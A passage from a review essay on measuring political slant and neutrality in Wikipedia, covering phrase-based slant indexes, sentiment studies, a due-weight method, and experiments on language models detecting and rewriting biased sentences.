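If an editor changed four of the mentions of "estate tax" to "death tax", the score would rise to 0.51, close to an even split. If the editor then added a paragraph that mentioned the minimum wage ten times, it would fall to 0.38. The index doesn't distinguish the first edit, which changes the wording, from the second, which changes only the subject matter, since "minimum wage" has no Republican synonym. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. A large share of its matches came from one phrase, "African American", which in Congress strongly predicts a liberal speaker.

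The index is also noisy when a text contains few of the phrases. In the example, an article that used "death tax" once and no other listed phrase would score 1.24, which corresponds to an impossible Bush vote share of 124%. The average newspaper in the original study used the phrases more than 13,000 times in a year. Even among legislators, estimated ideology correlated at only 0.61 with actual ideology. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated from this that about 63% of the variation in newspapers' scores was noise. The scores correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings of the newspapers.

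Phrase lists go out of date too. The 2005 list predates "Obamacare", so using that word does not affect an article's score. Researchers who still use the method can estimate a new list, as *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) did from the 2021 Congressional Record.

### Wikipedia's early lean

*Is Wikipedia Biased?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012) applied the 2005 phrases to Wikipedia. On its scale, 0 is neutral, negative scores lean Democratic and positive scores lean Republican. Of roughly 70,000 articles on US politics, about 60% contained none of the phrases, which left some 28,000 to measure.

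In Wikipedia's earliest years these articles leaned Democratic on average, and the lean shrank over the following decade. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein told Kellogg Insight that articles started in 2002 were typically much more slanted than those started in 2008, and that the differences between years mostly disappear after 2005. One of his guesses about the cause is that college students with fast campus connections were overrepresented among the first contributors.

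Most articles kept roughly the slant they started with, and the average moved mainly because editors created new articles that leaned the other way. Greenstein and Zhu, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2012), describe the result as "nearly equivalent use of words from both parties, akin to an NPOV" on average. That reading is generous, because an average near zero can consist of articles that lean in opposite directions, and someone who looks up one subject gets the slant of that article.

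Greenstein asked whether an article with no listed phrases is neutral or just unmeasured, and said that follow-up studies suggested it is neutral. That may be right about partisan wording, but an article can omit one side of a dispute without using any of the listed phrases from Congress.

### The comparison with Britannica

In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu later matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same subjects, all as they stood in June 2012. Matching helps with the minimum-wage problem because both articles in a pair must use the vocabulary of the subject. They also calculated "bias", the absolute value of slant, so that opposite leans would not cancel out.

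| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Listed phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of articles with any listed phrase | 73% | 34% |
| Bias per 1,000 words | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Wikipedia leaned slightly more Democratic than Britannica and had twice the bias. However, two-thirds of the Britannica articles contained no listed phrase and evidently counted as zeros in the averages. Without the zeros, average bias is about 0.19 for Wikipedia and 0.21 for Britannica. This comparison is rough because the remaining articles no longer cover the same subjects, but it suggests that the gap came mostly from how often articles contained any listed phrase. Longer articles are more likely to contain one, and when Greenstein and Zhu controlled for length, the gap in bias fell from 0.074 to 0.023.

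When the bias score is divided by article length, the result reverses and Wikipedia looks less biased. This reversal deserves little weight because the index is based on shares of phrases. An article twice as long with the same mix of phrases gets the same score, so dividing by length makes it look half as biased.

The slant also depended on the subject. In 19 of 23 topic areas, the two encyclopedias did not differ significantly. In the other four, Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration. Some phrases, such as "Saddam Hussein", have no partisan alternative. To check whether these explained the overall results, the researchers had a copy editor go through the list. The results held when they used only the 638 phrases that had a substitute.

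### Editors with opposing views

Greenstein and Zhu also found that doubling the number of revisions to a Wikipedia article was associated with a drop in bias of about 0.01, while doubling its length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. An earlier version of the study, *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2014), reports that the most-revised quarter of articles did not differ from their Britannica counterparts, while the median article still did. It suggests that longer articles were more biased because Wikipedia's editors tend to settle a dispute by adding the other side's point rather than cutting anything, whereas Britannica's editors had to make every article fit its space.

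In *Open Content, Linus' Law, and Neutral Point of View*, the same researchers found that articles became more neutral with more contributors, but that most articles attract little attention and their slant barely changes. Heavily edited articles differ from obscure ones in other respects, such as how much has been written about their subjects, so editing may not explain all of the association.

The number of editors may matter less than disagreement among them. Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, in *Does Participation in a Platform Change the Contributions from Contributors?*, found that people tend to edit articles that lean the opposite way from themselves, and that their contributions become more neutral over time. The change took about a year longer for Republicans than for Democrats. This finding seems to conflict with the study of corrected editors by Pavalanathan and colleagues, in which individuals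 changed only a little, though that study counted different words.

Johnson and colleagues note that nobody has compared this method's estimates of editors' politics, which are based on the phrases they add or remove, with what editors say they believe. They prefer a survey by Shi and colleagues, who contacted 500 editors and got 118 replies. In that study, politically mixed groups argued more constructively on articles' discussion pages and produced better articles, including on scientific subjects. The survey also showed that the articles people choose to edit are a poor guide to their politics.

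### Sentiment toward public figures

Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, measured the sentiment that Wikipedia attaches to people and organizations. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report. Rozado took 1,628 politically aligned terms, mostly names from existing lists, and found the paragraphs that mentioned them in an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model already dated by 2024, labelled up to 200 paragraphs per term as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) toward the person or organization named.

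Right-leaning names had lower average sentiment than left-leaning ones in eight of ten groups: US presidents, senators, representatives, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists, news organizations and Western prime ministers. The other two groups, British members of Parliament and American think tanks, showed no meaningful gap. Rozado calls the tendency "mild to moderate" and concludes that Wikipedia is not meeting its neutrality policy.

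An obvious objection to measuring slant by sentiment is that some people have done worse things than others. To check that his sentiment labels made sense, Rozado confirmed that Wikipedia mentions Nelson Mandela with positive sentiment and Joseph Goebbels with negative sentiment. The gap between the two isn't a fault in the encyclopedia. It shows that the measure responds to what people did as well as to how editors wrote about them.

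Bayer (2024), in a review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, gives the labels for the last term in the published data, the Yankee Institute, a conservative think tank. The model marked one paragraph as negative, apparently because it reported that a trade union had "clashed frequently" with the institute. It marked another paragraph as positive, where the institute appears at the end of a former politician's long list of charity and arts posts. Neither paragraph praises or criticizes the institute. Bayer also points out that Rozado did not report checking the labels against those of expert human raters.

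Rozado considers a narrower version of the objection, that conservatives may make more negative statements, which Wikipedia then reports. He replies that the evidence about conservatives' emotions is mixed, and that he told the model to label the sentiment toward the person rather than the sentiment of the person's own remarks. That doesn't answer the point about conduct, because an accurate sentence about a fraud conviction is negative toward the person convicted.

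A stronger reply is that the pattern recurs in so many groups. One scandal can explain one senator's score, but it is harder to believe that right-leaning senators, governors, judges, journalists and newspapers all behaved worse than their left-leaning counterparts. Anyone who says so is making a large claim that needs evidence of its own. The British result complicates matters for both sides, since it fits neither a general hostility among editors toward the right nor generally worse conduct on the right. (Among Western leaders, the lowest score belonged to Tony Abbott and one of the two highest to Scott Morrison, both conservative prime ministers of Australia.)

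The same reply is much weaker against the suggestion that the sources are unequal. If the newspapers and books that Wikipedia cites are harsher about the American right, that alone could lower right-leaning scores in every American group, and the policy tells editors to reflect such sources. A critic can answer that editors decide which sources count as reliable, so the slant may have entered through those decisions.

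A researcher could test both explanations by comparing the sentiment of each person's Wikipedia article with that of the sources it cites, and then comparing those sources with reputable ones the editors did not use. An article harsher than its cited sources would suggest that the writing contributed to the disparity, and cited sources harsher than the unused ones would suggest that the choice of sources did. Johnson and colleagues recommend sentiment analysis only for tightly controlled comparisons, such as between an article and a source it cites. Until someone makes these comparisons, Rozado's figures are good evidence of a disparity in the 2022 text but weak evidence about its cause.

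### Choosing a baseline

These studies all have to define zero. In the slant index it is a midpoint between two American parties, and in Rozado's study it is equal sentiment toward left and right. Wikipedia's policy uses the reliable sources as its baseline, which Johnson and colleagues stress is not a "middle ground". If the reliable literature on a subject uses one party's vocabulary, a faithful article will score away from zero. Its score would also shift if the parties changed their vocabulary, even if nobody edited the article. Gentzkow and Shapiro said that their index could compare newspapers with one another but not with a standard of unbiased reporting.

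The political centre also differs from country to country. Bayer quotes Jimmy Wales, who said in 2006 that English speakers worldwide are slightly more liberal than Americans, and that it would be "preposterous" to require editors to match the US population. Eight of Rozado's ten groups are American. As for equality, Bayer's counterexample is Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, which is 97% male because 97% of the winners are men.

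Johnson and colleagues warn of several other mistakes:

- Using another encyclopedia as the neutral standard. No neutral body of text exists, and some rivals, such as Conservapedia, set out to be different, so finding a difference may be trivial.
- Judging an edit in isolation. Someone who deletes a paragraph about a scandal may be whitewashing the subject, or may be moving the material to an article of its own.
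- Treating one day's text as settled, especially when the news is still developing.
- Scoring sources by publisher. English Wikipedia's editors accept HuffPost on most subjects but not on politics, and *Forbes* when a staff member wrote the piece but not when an outside contributor did.

Publisher ratings also cover too few citations. Johnson and colleagues discuss a study of 29 million Wikipedia citations in which researchers could match only 16.6% to a political rating.

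### Comparing an article with its sources

A direct measure of due weight would avoid partisan vocabulary altogether. Johnson and colleagues say that it would have to extract an article's claims, estimate how prominent each one is and compare the result with outside sources. They don't supply a procedure, but a simple one might go like this:

1. Fix the question and the date, and write down which kinds of source count as reliable.
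2. Collect the sources without using the article's own reference list, which may be the thing that is slanted.
3. Have two people independently record which view each source supports, without having seen the article, and check how often they agree.
4. Record in the same way how much of the article's discussion goes to each view.
5. Add up the differences between the two sets of shares and halve the total. The result is the share of the discussion that would have to change.

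Suppose 40 reliable sources discuss whether the Veldry Dam's residents received fair compensation. In 28 (70%) the author says no, in 10 (25%) yes, and in 2 (5%) that the records are too poor to tell. The Wikipedia article creates false balance by splitting its discussion evenly between "no" and "yes". Its shares differ from those in the sources by 20, 25 and 5 points, so the article is off by 25 points.

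Suppose that 15 of the 28 critical sources only repeat one newspaper's investigation. If the coders count those 15 as a single source, the shares become 54%, 38% and 8%, and the article is off by only about 12 points. The article hasn't changed, and neither way of counting is clearly wrong. Prominence also depends on more than the number of sources, since one standard history may deserve more weight than a dozen news reports.

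The policy doesn't require exact proportions. It allows editors to leave out the view of a tiny minority, so giving no space to the two authors who distrust the records may be correct, although the formula counts it as an error. The formula also doesn't account for order, so an article could have perfect shares and still put everything favourable to the dam at the bottom.

The hardest problem is deciding which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors judge sources case by case, with no fixed list. A researcher who adopts their judgments can't detect a slant in them. Using other judgments avoids this, but critics can then object that the measure tests the article against a rule its editors never accepted. Comparing an article with its sources also can't reveal views that no one published. If no reporter interviewed the displaced residents, for example, an article that omits their view will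 still match its sources.

Judge models can rate whole articles without the counting, but the ratings from the four models in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) still agreed only moderately. Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to measure neutrality in more than one way and to report every result. For the dam, researchers would publish both the 25 and the 12, with the list of sources, so that anyone who objected to how the coders counted the newspaper investigation could redo the calculation.

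## Experiments on whether models can spot and repair biased sentences

The detectors described so far learned what editors object to by training on thousands of past corrections. A simpler method is to put the neutrality policy in a general-purpose language model's prompt and ask the model to apply it. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test of this approach in *Seeing Like an AI*. They asked three models to spot biased sentences, had one of the models rewrite such sentences, and asked people whether they preferred the model's rewrites or those of Wikipedia's editors.

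The study was first released in 2024 and presented in May 2026. It tested ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and Mistral-Medium from the French company Mistral, all of which date from 2023 and early 2024. Current models may do much better.

### Spotting the biased sentence

The researchers drew 300 sentences from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. Half were sentences that an editor had corrected for neutrality, and half were corrected versions. The models had to label each one "biased" or "neutral" and give a reason. The prompt defined neutrality in one of three ways:

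- Minimal: no definition at all.
- Policy: the five main rules of Wikipedia's policy, one line each.
- Scoped: four rules about wording only, to suit a corpus that contains corrections of wording and not of weight.

Each prompt included either no examples or ten labelled sentences on the same broad topic. Across three models, this made 18 combinations, which produced 5,358 usable answers.

Average accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 55% and GPT-4 61%. No model did significantly better with one prompt than with another. The best of the 18 combinations, GPT-4 with the five policy rules and no examples, scored 63%.

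The 64% that Ashkinaze and colleagues give in their abstract comes from a separate run. They gave GPT-4 the scoped rules and 20 labelled examples, with explanations of the labels that the model had generated itself, then tested it on 90 new sentences. With so few sentences the standard error is about five points, so the 64% is no real improvement on the 63%. Having the model write its own prompt gave 61%, and asking it to name the type of bias first gave 60%.

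The experiment is only weak evidence that showing a model the policy is useless. Even the minimal prompt defined a statement as biased if it "slightly violates the NPOV policy". That policy was probably in the training data of all three models, so naming it may have supplied much of what the other prompts spelled out. The policy prompt also contained only the headings of the five rules, without the pages of explanation and examples that editors rely on.

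Some of the "errors" were probably faults in the labels. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by randomly relabelling 5.6% of the biased sentences as neutral, and average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. They didn't relabel any "neutral" sentences, though some of those may still be biased, because an editor's correction can leave other problems in a sentence. If a sixth of the labels in each half were wrong, which is roughly what Zhong and colleagues found for "before" sentences in a similar collection, a flawless judge would score about 83%. GPT-4 scored about 20 points below that, so bad labels at this rate could explain only part of its shortfall.

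The task is also hard for anyone who sees only the sentence. The classifier that Zhong and colleagues trained on labelled sentences beat the simplest guess by about 13 points, the same as GPT-4's best lead over guessing in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the two sets of sentences differ. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not have people label the same 300 sentences. Those labels would have shown how much of the difficulty lay in the task.

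### How the models went wrong

ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium erred in opposite directions, while GPT-4's errors split about evenly. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased when only half of them were. Given its accuracy, it must have flagged nearly four in five of the corrected sentences. Mistral-Medium let too many biased sentences through. Ten examples brought ChatGPT 3.5's share of "biased" verdicts down to 59%, closer to the true share, but hardly changed its accuracy. An audit of Wikipedia would have made the encyclopedia look very biased if it used ChatGPT 3.5 and fairly neutral if it used Mistral-Medium.

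Most sentences were either easy or hard throughout the experiment. The easy ones contained obviously biased wording, such as one that credited a novel's character with "a brilliant demonstration" of a change. Among the hard ones, which had no such wording, one said that a bill "protects americans against discrimination" based on their genes. The editor presumably objected that "protects" assumes the law works. Another described how far people could see across Lake Michigan on a clear day, and many human readers would also miss the problem the editor saw in it.

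Relying on giveaway words also produced false alarms. One corrected sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools, while noting that the Secret Service protects presidents' children. Models marked the sentence as biased, and GPT-4 explained that calling Obama a hypocrite was "an opinion stated as a fact". But the sentence attributes the accusation to the advertisement, which is how the policy tells editors to handle opinions. (An editor might still ask whether the article should mention the advertisement at all, but that is a question of weight.)

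Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence saying that Iran's rulers had denounced the necktie as a "decadent symbol of western oppression". The model flagged the phrase as if it were Wikipedia's own view. ChatGPT 3.5 flagged the word "zionist" in a description of Lehi, a paramilitary group in British-ruled Palestine, although *Britannica* would also call the group Zionist. GPT-4 did not flag that sentence.

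A word list would fail on the first two sentences in the same way. These models could certainly parse "the advertisement called Obama a hypocrite", and would probably have answered correctly if asked who made the accusation. Oddly, they did not reliably use that information when asked about bias.

### Rewriting the sentence

Editors often find the problem first and then want help with the wording. In the second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote 200 sentences that editors had already corrected for neutrality. In half of the runs it rewrote each sentence directly. In the other half it first wrote a paragraph about how the sentence violated the policy, then used that critique to revise the sentence. This method borrows from Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own output against written principles. The researchers ran each method with and without an instruction to change as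 few words as possible.

They compared the words that GPT-4 removed with those the Wikipedia editor had removed, ignoring punctuation and very common words such as "the". If *A* is the set of words the model removed and *B* the set the editor removed, then:

precision = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

recall = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|

Averaged over all four conditions, GPT-4 made 79% of the removals the editor had made (recall), but 37% of its own removals matched the editor's (precision). The rest of what it removed was wording the editor had kept.

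These formulas treat the editor as always right, and they ignore additions. A model that deleted the one offending word and then added a paragraph of praise would score 100% on both. The researchers therefore also counted the words added. On average GPT-4 removed 5.8 words per sentence and added 8.0, while editors removed 2.4 and added 1.4. Editors mostly delete, and the model mostly added. The results for the separate conditions complicate this contrast:

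| Who rewrote the sentence | Words removed | Words added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, directly, with the extra instruction | 3.4 | 2.8 | 47% | 67% |
| GPT-4, directly | 5.4 | 5.1 | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-4, after a critique, with the extra instruction | 6.1 | 6.8 | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-4, after a critique | 8.4 | 17.5 | 29% | 89% |
| Wikipedia editors | 2.4 | 1.4 | – | – |

When GPT-4 rewrote sentences directly, it removed slightly more than it added, as editors do. The excess additions came from the critique method, especially the version without the extra instruction, whose rewrites averaged 47 words, compared with about 28 for the editors' versions. The critique prompt asked for the "specific ways" in which the sentence violated the policy. Like Sanger's prompt, it implied that there was more than one problem to find, and GPT-4 then had a paragraph of objections to address.

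With the extra instruction to show restraint, direct rewriting made the fewest needless removals but left in a third of the words that editors had taken out.

### The "unfortunately" case

One of the sentences began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java" and went on, in broken English, to say that this was especially because they thought it out of date. The Wikipedia editor removed a single word, "unfortunately". (Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a deletion, though their side-by-side comparison appears to show "Nowadays" in its place.)

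When it rewrote the sentence directly, GPT-4 also dropped "unfortunately". It changed the rest of the sentence to say that the language was rarely used, "possibly because it is perceived as out of date". Excluding very common words, GPT-4 removed "unfortunately", "especially" and "think", while the editor removed only "unfortunately", so precision is 33% and recall is 100%.

After a critique, GPT-4 wrote that the language was "less commonly" used, "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". This revision removed "unfortunately", "rarely", "especially", "think" and "date". Recall stayed at 100%, but precision fell to 20%.

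The direct rewrite fixed the grammar, which most editors would welcome. But it also added "possibly", though GPT-4 had no source suggesting that the reason was in doubt. The other version dropped the reason, since "changes in linguistic preferences" only restates that fewer people use the language. An editor reviewing either rewrite would have to check several changes against the source to get one correction that a person made in a few seconds.

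In other examples, the model adds faults of its own. A caption described Mathew Brady as a "noted" photographer. The editor deleted the word. GPT-4 also deleted it after its critique, but then described Brady as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is the same puffery in more words. Precision and recall miss this because they measure only whether the right word was removed.

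Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites by hand and found unneeded additions in 14 of them. These were most often hedges or mentions of another side. For instance, GPT-4 added to a sentence about software that the level of support "can vary" and that readers should verify it. The researchers found no invented facts. The closest was a statement that the scientific community widely accepts evolution, which is true but was not needed to make the sentence neutral.

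### What readers preferred

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 147 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. After a short lesson on neutral language, each person made ten comparisons. Each comparison showed the biased original and two unlabeled rewrites, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4 with the extra instruction to change little. Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral in 70% of comparisons when it had rewritten directly, and in 69% when it had written a critique first.

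Participants in the original study could not answer "neither", so the researchers ran a follow-up with 20 people that allowed it. About a fifth of the answers reported no substantial difference. Participants still chose GPT-4 more often, by 56% to 15% for direct rewriting and 61% to 25% for the critique method.

Better grammar may have helped GPT-4's sentences get higher neutrality ratings, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. People also found the sentences more fluent, in 65% of comparisons for direct rewriting and 57% for the critique method. If fluency had driven the neutrality ratings, the critique version should have lost much of its lead on neutrality too, but it lost only one point.

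GPT-4's sentences may also have been more neutral than the editors'. An editor may fix one word and leave other bias in the sentence, and the precision formula counts every further improvement as a mistake. One original sentence said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is even more confident. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in the other. The Manual of Style advises caution with "claims", but unless good sources show that the treatments work, either version is better than the editor's.

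Not all of the apparent gains are improvements. Ashkinaze and colleagues also credit the models with removing the word "gimmick", which the editor had kept, from a sentence about a wrestler. In professional wrestling, a gimmick is a performer's character, so the editor may have kept the word because it was accurate. The version that replaced it with "persona" also called the man's freestyle raps "engaging".

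The remaining explanation is that readers and editors want different things. The participants had neither the article nor its sources, so a needless "possibly" could only look careful to them. Training did not change this, as the people who got all three practice questions right preferred GPT-4 even more often, in 75% of comparisons. That is some evidence that they had not misunderstood the lesson, but the lesson was about wording, and nobody can learn from three practice questions how much certainty a source supports. The design may also have helped GPT-4, because the changes in the rewrites were marked and a sentence with more markings may have looked more thorough.

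Editors may also hold back for social reasons. Bayer and Bri reviewed the study in July 2026 for the *Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for one another. Their review, in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, suggests that editors may change other people's writing sparingly to preserve collegiality, even if the text is somewhat worse as a result. That fits Reagle's account of neutrality as a process. An editor who expects others to follow can fix the worst word and leave the rest to them, whereas the participants judged each sentence as a finished product.

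Editors' complaints about models are mostly about tasks other than repairing biased sentences. In the interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), they described model-written text as overly positive or promotional, and one said that "puffery peacock terms" turn up especially when a model writes something from scratch. These complaints do not show that editors would reject a model's repair of a single sentence. Testing that would require running the comparison with editors as the judges. Ashkinaze and colleagues say a panel of editors would have been ideal but is difficult to assemble.

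The results are therefore good evidence that American readers like this kind of rewrite, but only weak evidence that it is more neutral in Wikipedia's sense. From these data, I would guess that real improvements and a taste for careful-sounding prose each explain more of the preference than grammar does.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with models released this year. The closest is *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026), which tested repair on 107 sentences that editors had brought to Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard, a page for discussing disputed text, between 2020 and 2024. DeepSeek-V4 and a smaller Qwen3 model rewrote each sentence without being given the editor's complaint. A judge model that was given the complaint then assessed whether the rewrite had fully resolved it.

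The main question was how to give a model the policy, which runs to about 15,000 words. The usual method is to search it for the passages most similar to the sentence. For a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization", this finds advice on describing political movements but misses the applicable rule about stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice. Sun and colleagues instead had a model break the policy into 119 small rules, each with a condition and an action. For every sentence, the model checked each condition separately and passed on only the actions of the rules that applied.

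| What the model received | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Passages found by similarity (best result) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that applied | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Part of the jump from the first row, which seems to contradict the finding that the policy makes no difference, may come from the set-up. Under the published instructions, the model must copy the sentence unchanged if it has no guidance it can apply, and the scoring automatically fails any near-copy. If the runs without a policy used the same instructions, Qwen3's 6.5% mostly reflects copying sentences as instructed. Its rewrites in those runs got almost perfect marks for preserving the facts and for fluency, as copies would.

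The comparison between the other rows is fairer, but the differences are small. DeepSeek-V4 fixed about five more of the 107 sentences when given only the rules that applied than when given all of them. Omitting the step that made the rules concrete lowered the success rate by 4.6 points. "Make the text neutral" is harder to act on than an instruction to replace an evaluative description or attribute it to a named source.

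Two university students rated rewrites of the first 40 sentences and were much more lenient than the judge model. They thought 92% of the rewrites with selected rules had fixed the problem, while the judge accepted 70%. Neither figure shows whether Wikipedia's editors would have been satisfied. The test also did not compare the rewrites with editors' own corrections, so it can't show whether these newer models still change too much.

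Results from a different task suggest that some models newer than GPT-4 still rewrite most of the text they are given. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared people and models revising translations that other people had drafted. The human revisers changed 52% of the segments, while the models changed between 87% and 99%. Gemma-4 models left 6–8% unchanged, and Qwen3 models only 1–3%. These figures do not carry over directly to correcting biased sentences, because revising a translation leaves more room for taste than removing a loaded word does.

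### Training instead of prompting

A prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. The alternative is to train it on examples of neutral writing, as a team at Google did for answers to contested questions. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, started from PaLM 2, an older Google model, and worked in four steps:

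1. Four writers produced 300 answers to questions on 89 topics that divide Americans, such as the drinking age. Some answers were fair and others deliberately one-sided. The writers criticized one another's drafts, and three to five people then rated each answer for neutrality from 0 to 5.
2. The researchers trained PaLM 2 to imitate the 132 best answers. They left the model itself alone and trained a small add-on of a few million numbers.
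3. They trained a reward model, a program that predicts the rating people would give an answer, on all 300. The bad answers were useful here because they showed what should score low.
4. The model from step 2 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training adjusted the add-on to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

Gemini 1.5, a later Google model, judged the results. On the 300 original answers, its labels of "neutral" or "not neutral" had matched the human ratings 95% of the time.

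| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral | Gives supporting details | Oversimplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| Instruction to be neutral | 81% | 37% | 58% |
| Instruction and imitation | 97% | 58% | 31% |
| Instruction, imitation and reinforcement learning | 99% | 85% | 8% |

The instruction alone doubled the share of neutral answers but made them vaguer. Training restored the detail. The fully trained model did just as well on 30 topics not in the training data, whereas versions the researchers made by retraining the whole model gave less detail on new topics. Without the imitation step, in which the model learned from good examples, reinforcement learning reached only 84% neutral answers.

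Hoffmann and colleagues trained for a kind of neutrality that differs slightly from Wikipedia's. They wanted to reduce polarization by helping people understand opposing views, so they deliberately did not rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. They left out topics with a scientific consensus, which makes this a reasonable choice for a debate about the drinking age. An encyclopedia has to cover those topics, and a model that had learned to treat the two kinds of argument as equal could easily produce false balance there. One answer that scored 4 out of 5 described what people "on one side" and "on the other side" think without indicating how many hold each view.

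The measure of supporting details also has a weakness, because it gives credit for details whether or not they are true. The researchers report that the trained model still made things up.

Other projects train models for goals further from the policy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a method that teaches a model to take no stance on what a user has done. The model writes ten answers to each question, five after being told not to "endorse or critique", and the training favours those that GPT-5 mini classes as neutral. This may be sensible for a chatbot giving personal advice, but it would encourage a model writing an encyclopedia to make the mistake of stating facts as opinions.

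Editors' own corrections are the natural data for training models to repair biased sentences. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for machine-written news, uses BART, a small model trained on the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. Its rewrites scored 0.93 on a measure of word overlap with the reference versions, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's best condition in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues scored 0.64. However, the test sentences were different, and a program that copied its input would also score well on sentences that needed only one change. A model trained on one-word corrections does tend to make small edits, but small edits are not always safe. The trained models of Radwan and colleagues introduced fabricated content at a rate of 3.6% for the larger model and 5.3% for the smaller.

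Models can also be trained to edit with restraint. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to online arguments. The edits that people rated most human-like changed a single word or cut a redundant phrase. One of the worst replaced the word "Sorry" with an unrelated sentence about self-protection. Anyone designing a similar reward for Wikipedia would have to decide whose preferences to use. Editors' corrections would teach a model to delete only "unfortunately", while the choices of the 147 readers would teach it to rewrite the rest of the sentence too.

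## Experiments on how models change tone and certainty when they write

Most people who ask a language model to write or polish text don't mention neutrality. They want an essay or fewer grammar mistakes, and any change in tone or certainty is a side effect. An editor who pastes the result into an encyclopedia also adds those changes. Researchers have mostly studied these changes in student essays, scientific abstracts and chat answers, so their findings apply only partly to encyclopedia articles.

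### Essays that take no side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to use however they liked. The other 45 wrote unaided. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral.

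Twenty-seven of the 55 were heavy users, defined in the study as people who had the model generate about 40% or more of their text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among them than among people who wrote unaided. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided writers had stayed neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%.

With only 27 heavy users, each essay moves their share by almost four points. Participants were randomly given access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. Someone without strong views about money may have been happier to let it do the writing, and would have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing all 55 participants who had access with all 45 who didn't would remove that problem, but would also dilute any effect, since 12 of the 55 refused to use the model to generate their essay at all.

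Participants also requested some of the neutrality. One heavy user asked for an opening from "an objective point of view", then a more subjective passage, and then a paragraph that represented both fairly. The finished essay recommends "a balanced approach". In other cases the model added balance without being asked. When a participant seeking arguments for one side asked how money leads to happiness, the model began its answer by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted".

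Taking no side is a fault in an argued essay, because the writer's job is to answer the question. In an encyclopedia, taking no side may be right for an open question like this one, but not for a settled one. The trial used only this question, so it can't show whether the model would be just as noncommittal about a settled question, such as the shape of the Earth. Including a few settled questions would have made the trial far more informative about reference text.

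### Revising a finished draft

For a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had received an expert's comments and then written a second draft, so the researchers could compare a model's revision with the writer's own. They gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model (version 3.5 in some parts of the paper and 4.5 in others), with five kinds of instruction:

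- General: revise the essay.
- Minimal: rewrite it at a similar length.
- Grammar: revise it for grammar.
- Completion: write the rest, given the first paragraph.
- Expansion: add detail and depth.

The researchers report large changes even for "minimal" edits, but that prompt asked for a rewrite, so those changes are weak evidence about whether models can edit lightly, which the grammar instruction tests better.

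To measure changes in meaning, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They plotted the essays on a two-dimensional map. The students' own revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions generally moved them further and in much the same direction.

Grammar edits also moved the essays, but mainly when the model had received the expert's comments. On one version of the map, Gemini's grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.033 with the comments and 0.012 without them, and GPT-5 mini's shifted them by 0.042 and 0.013. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that received them along with "revise this essay for grammar" had conflicting instructions. The claim that grammar edits alter meaning is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract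 implies.

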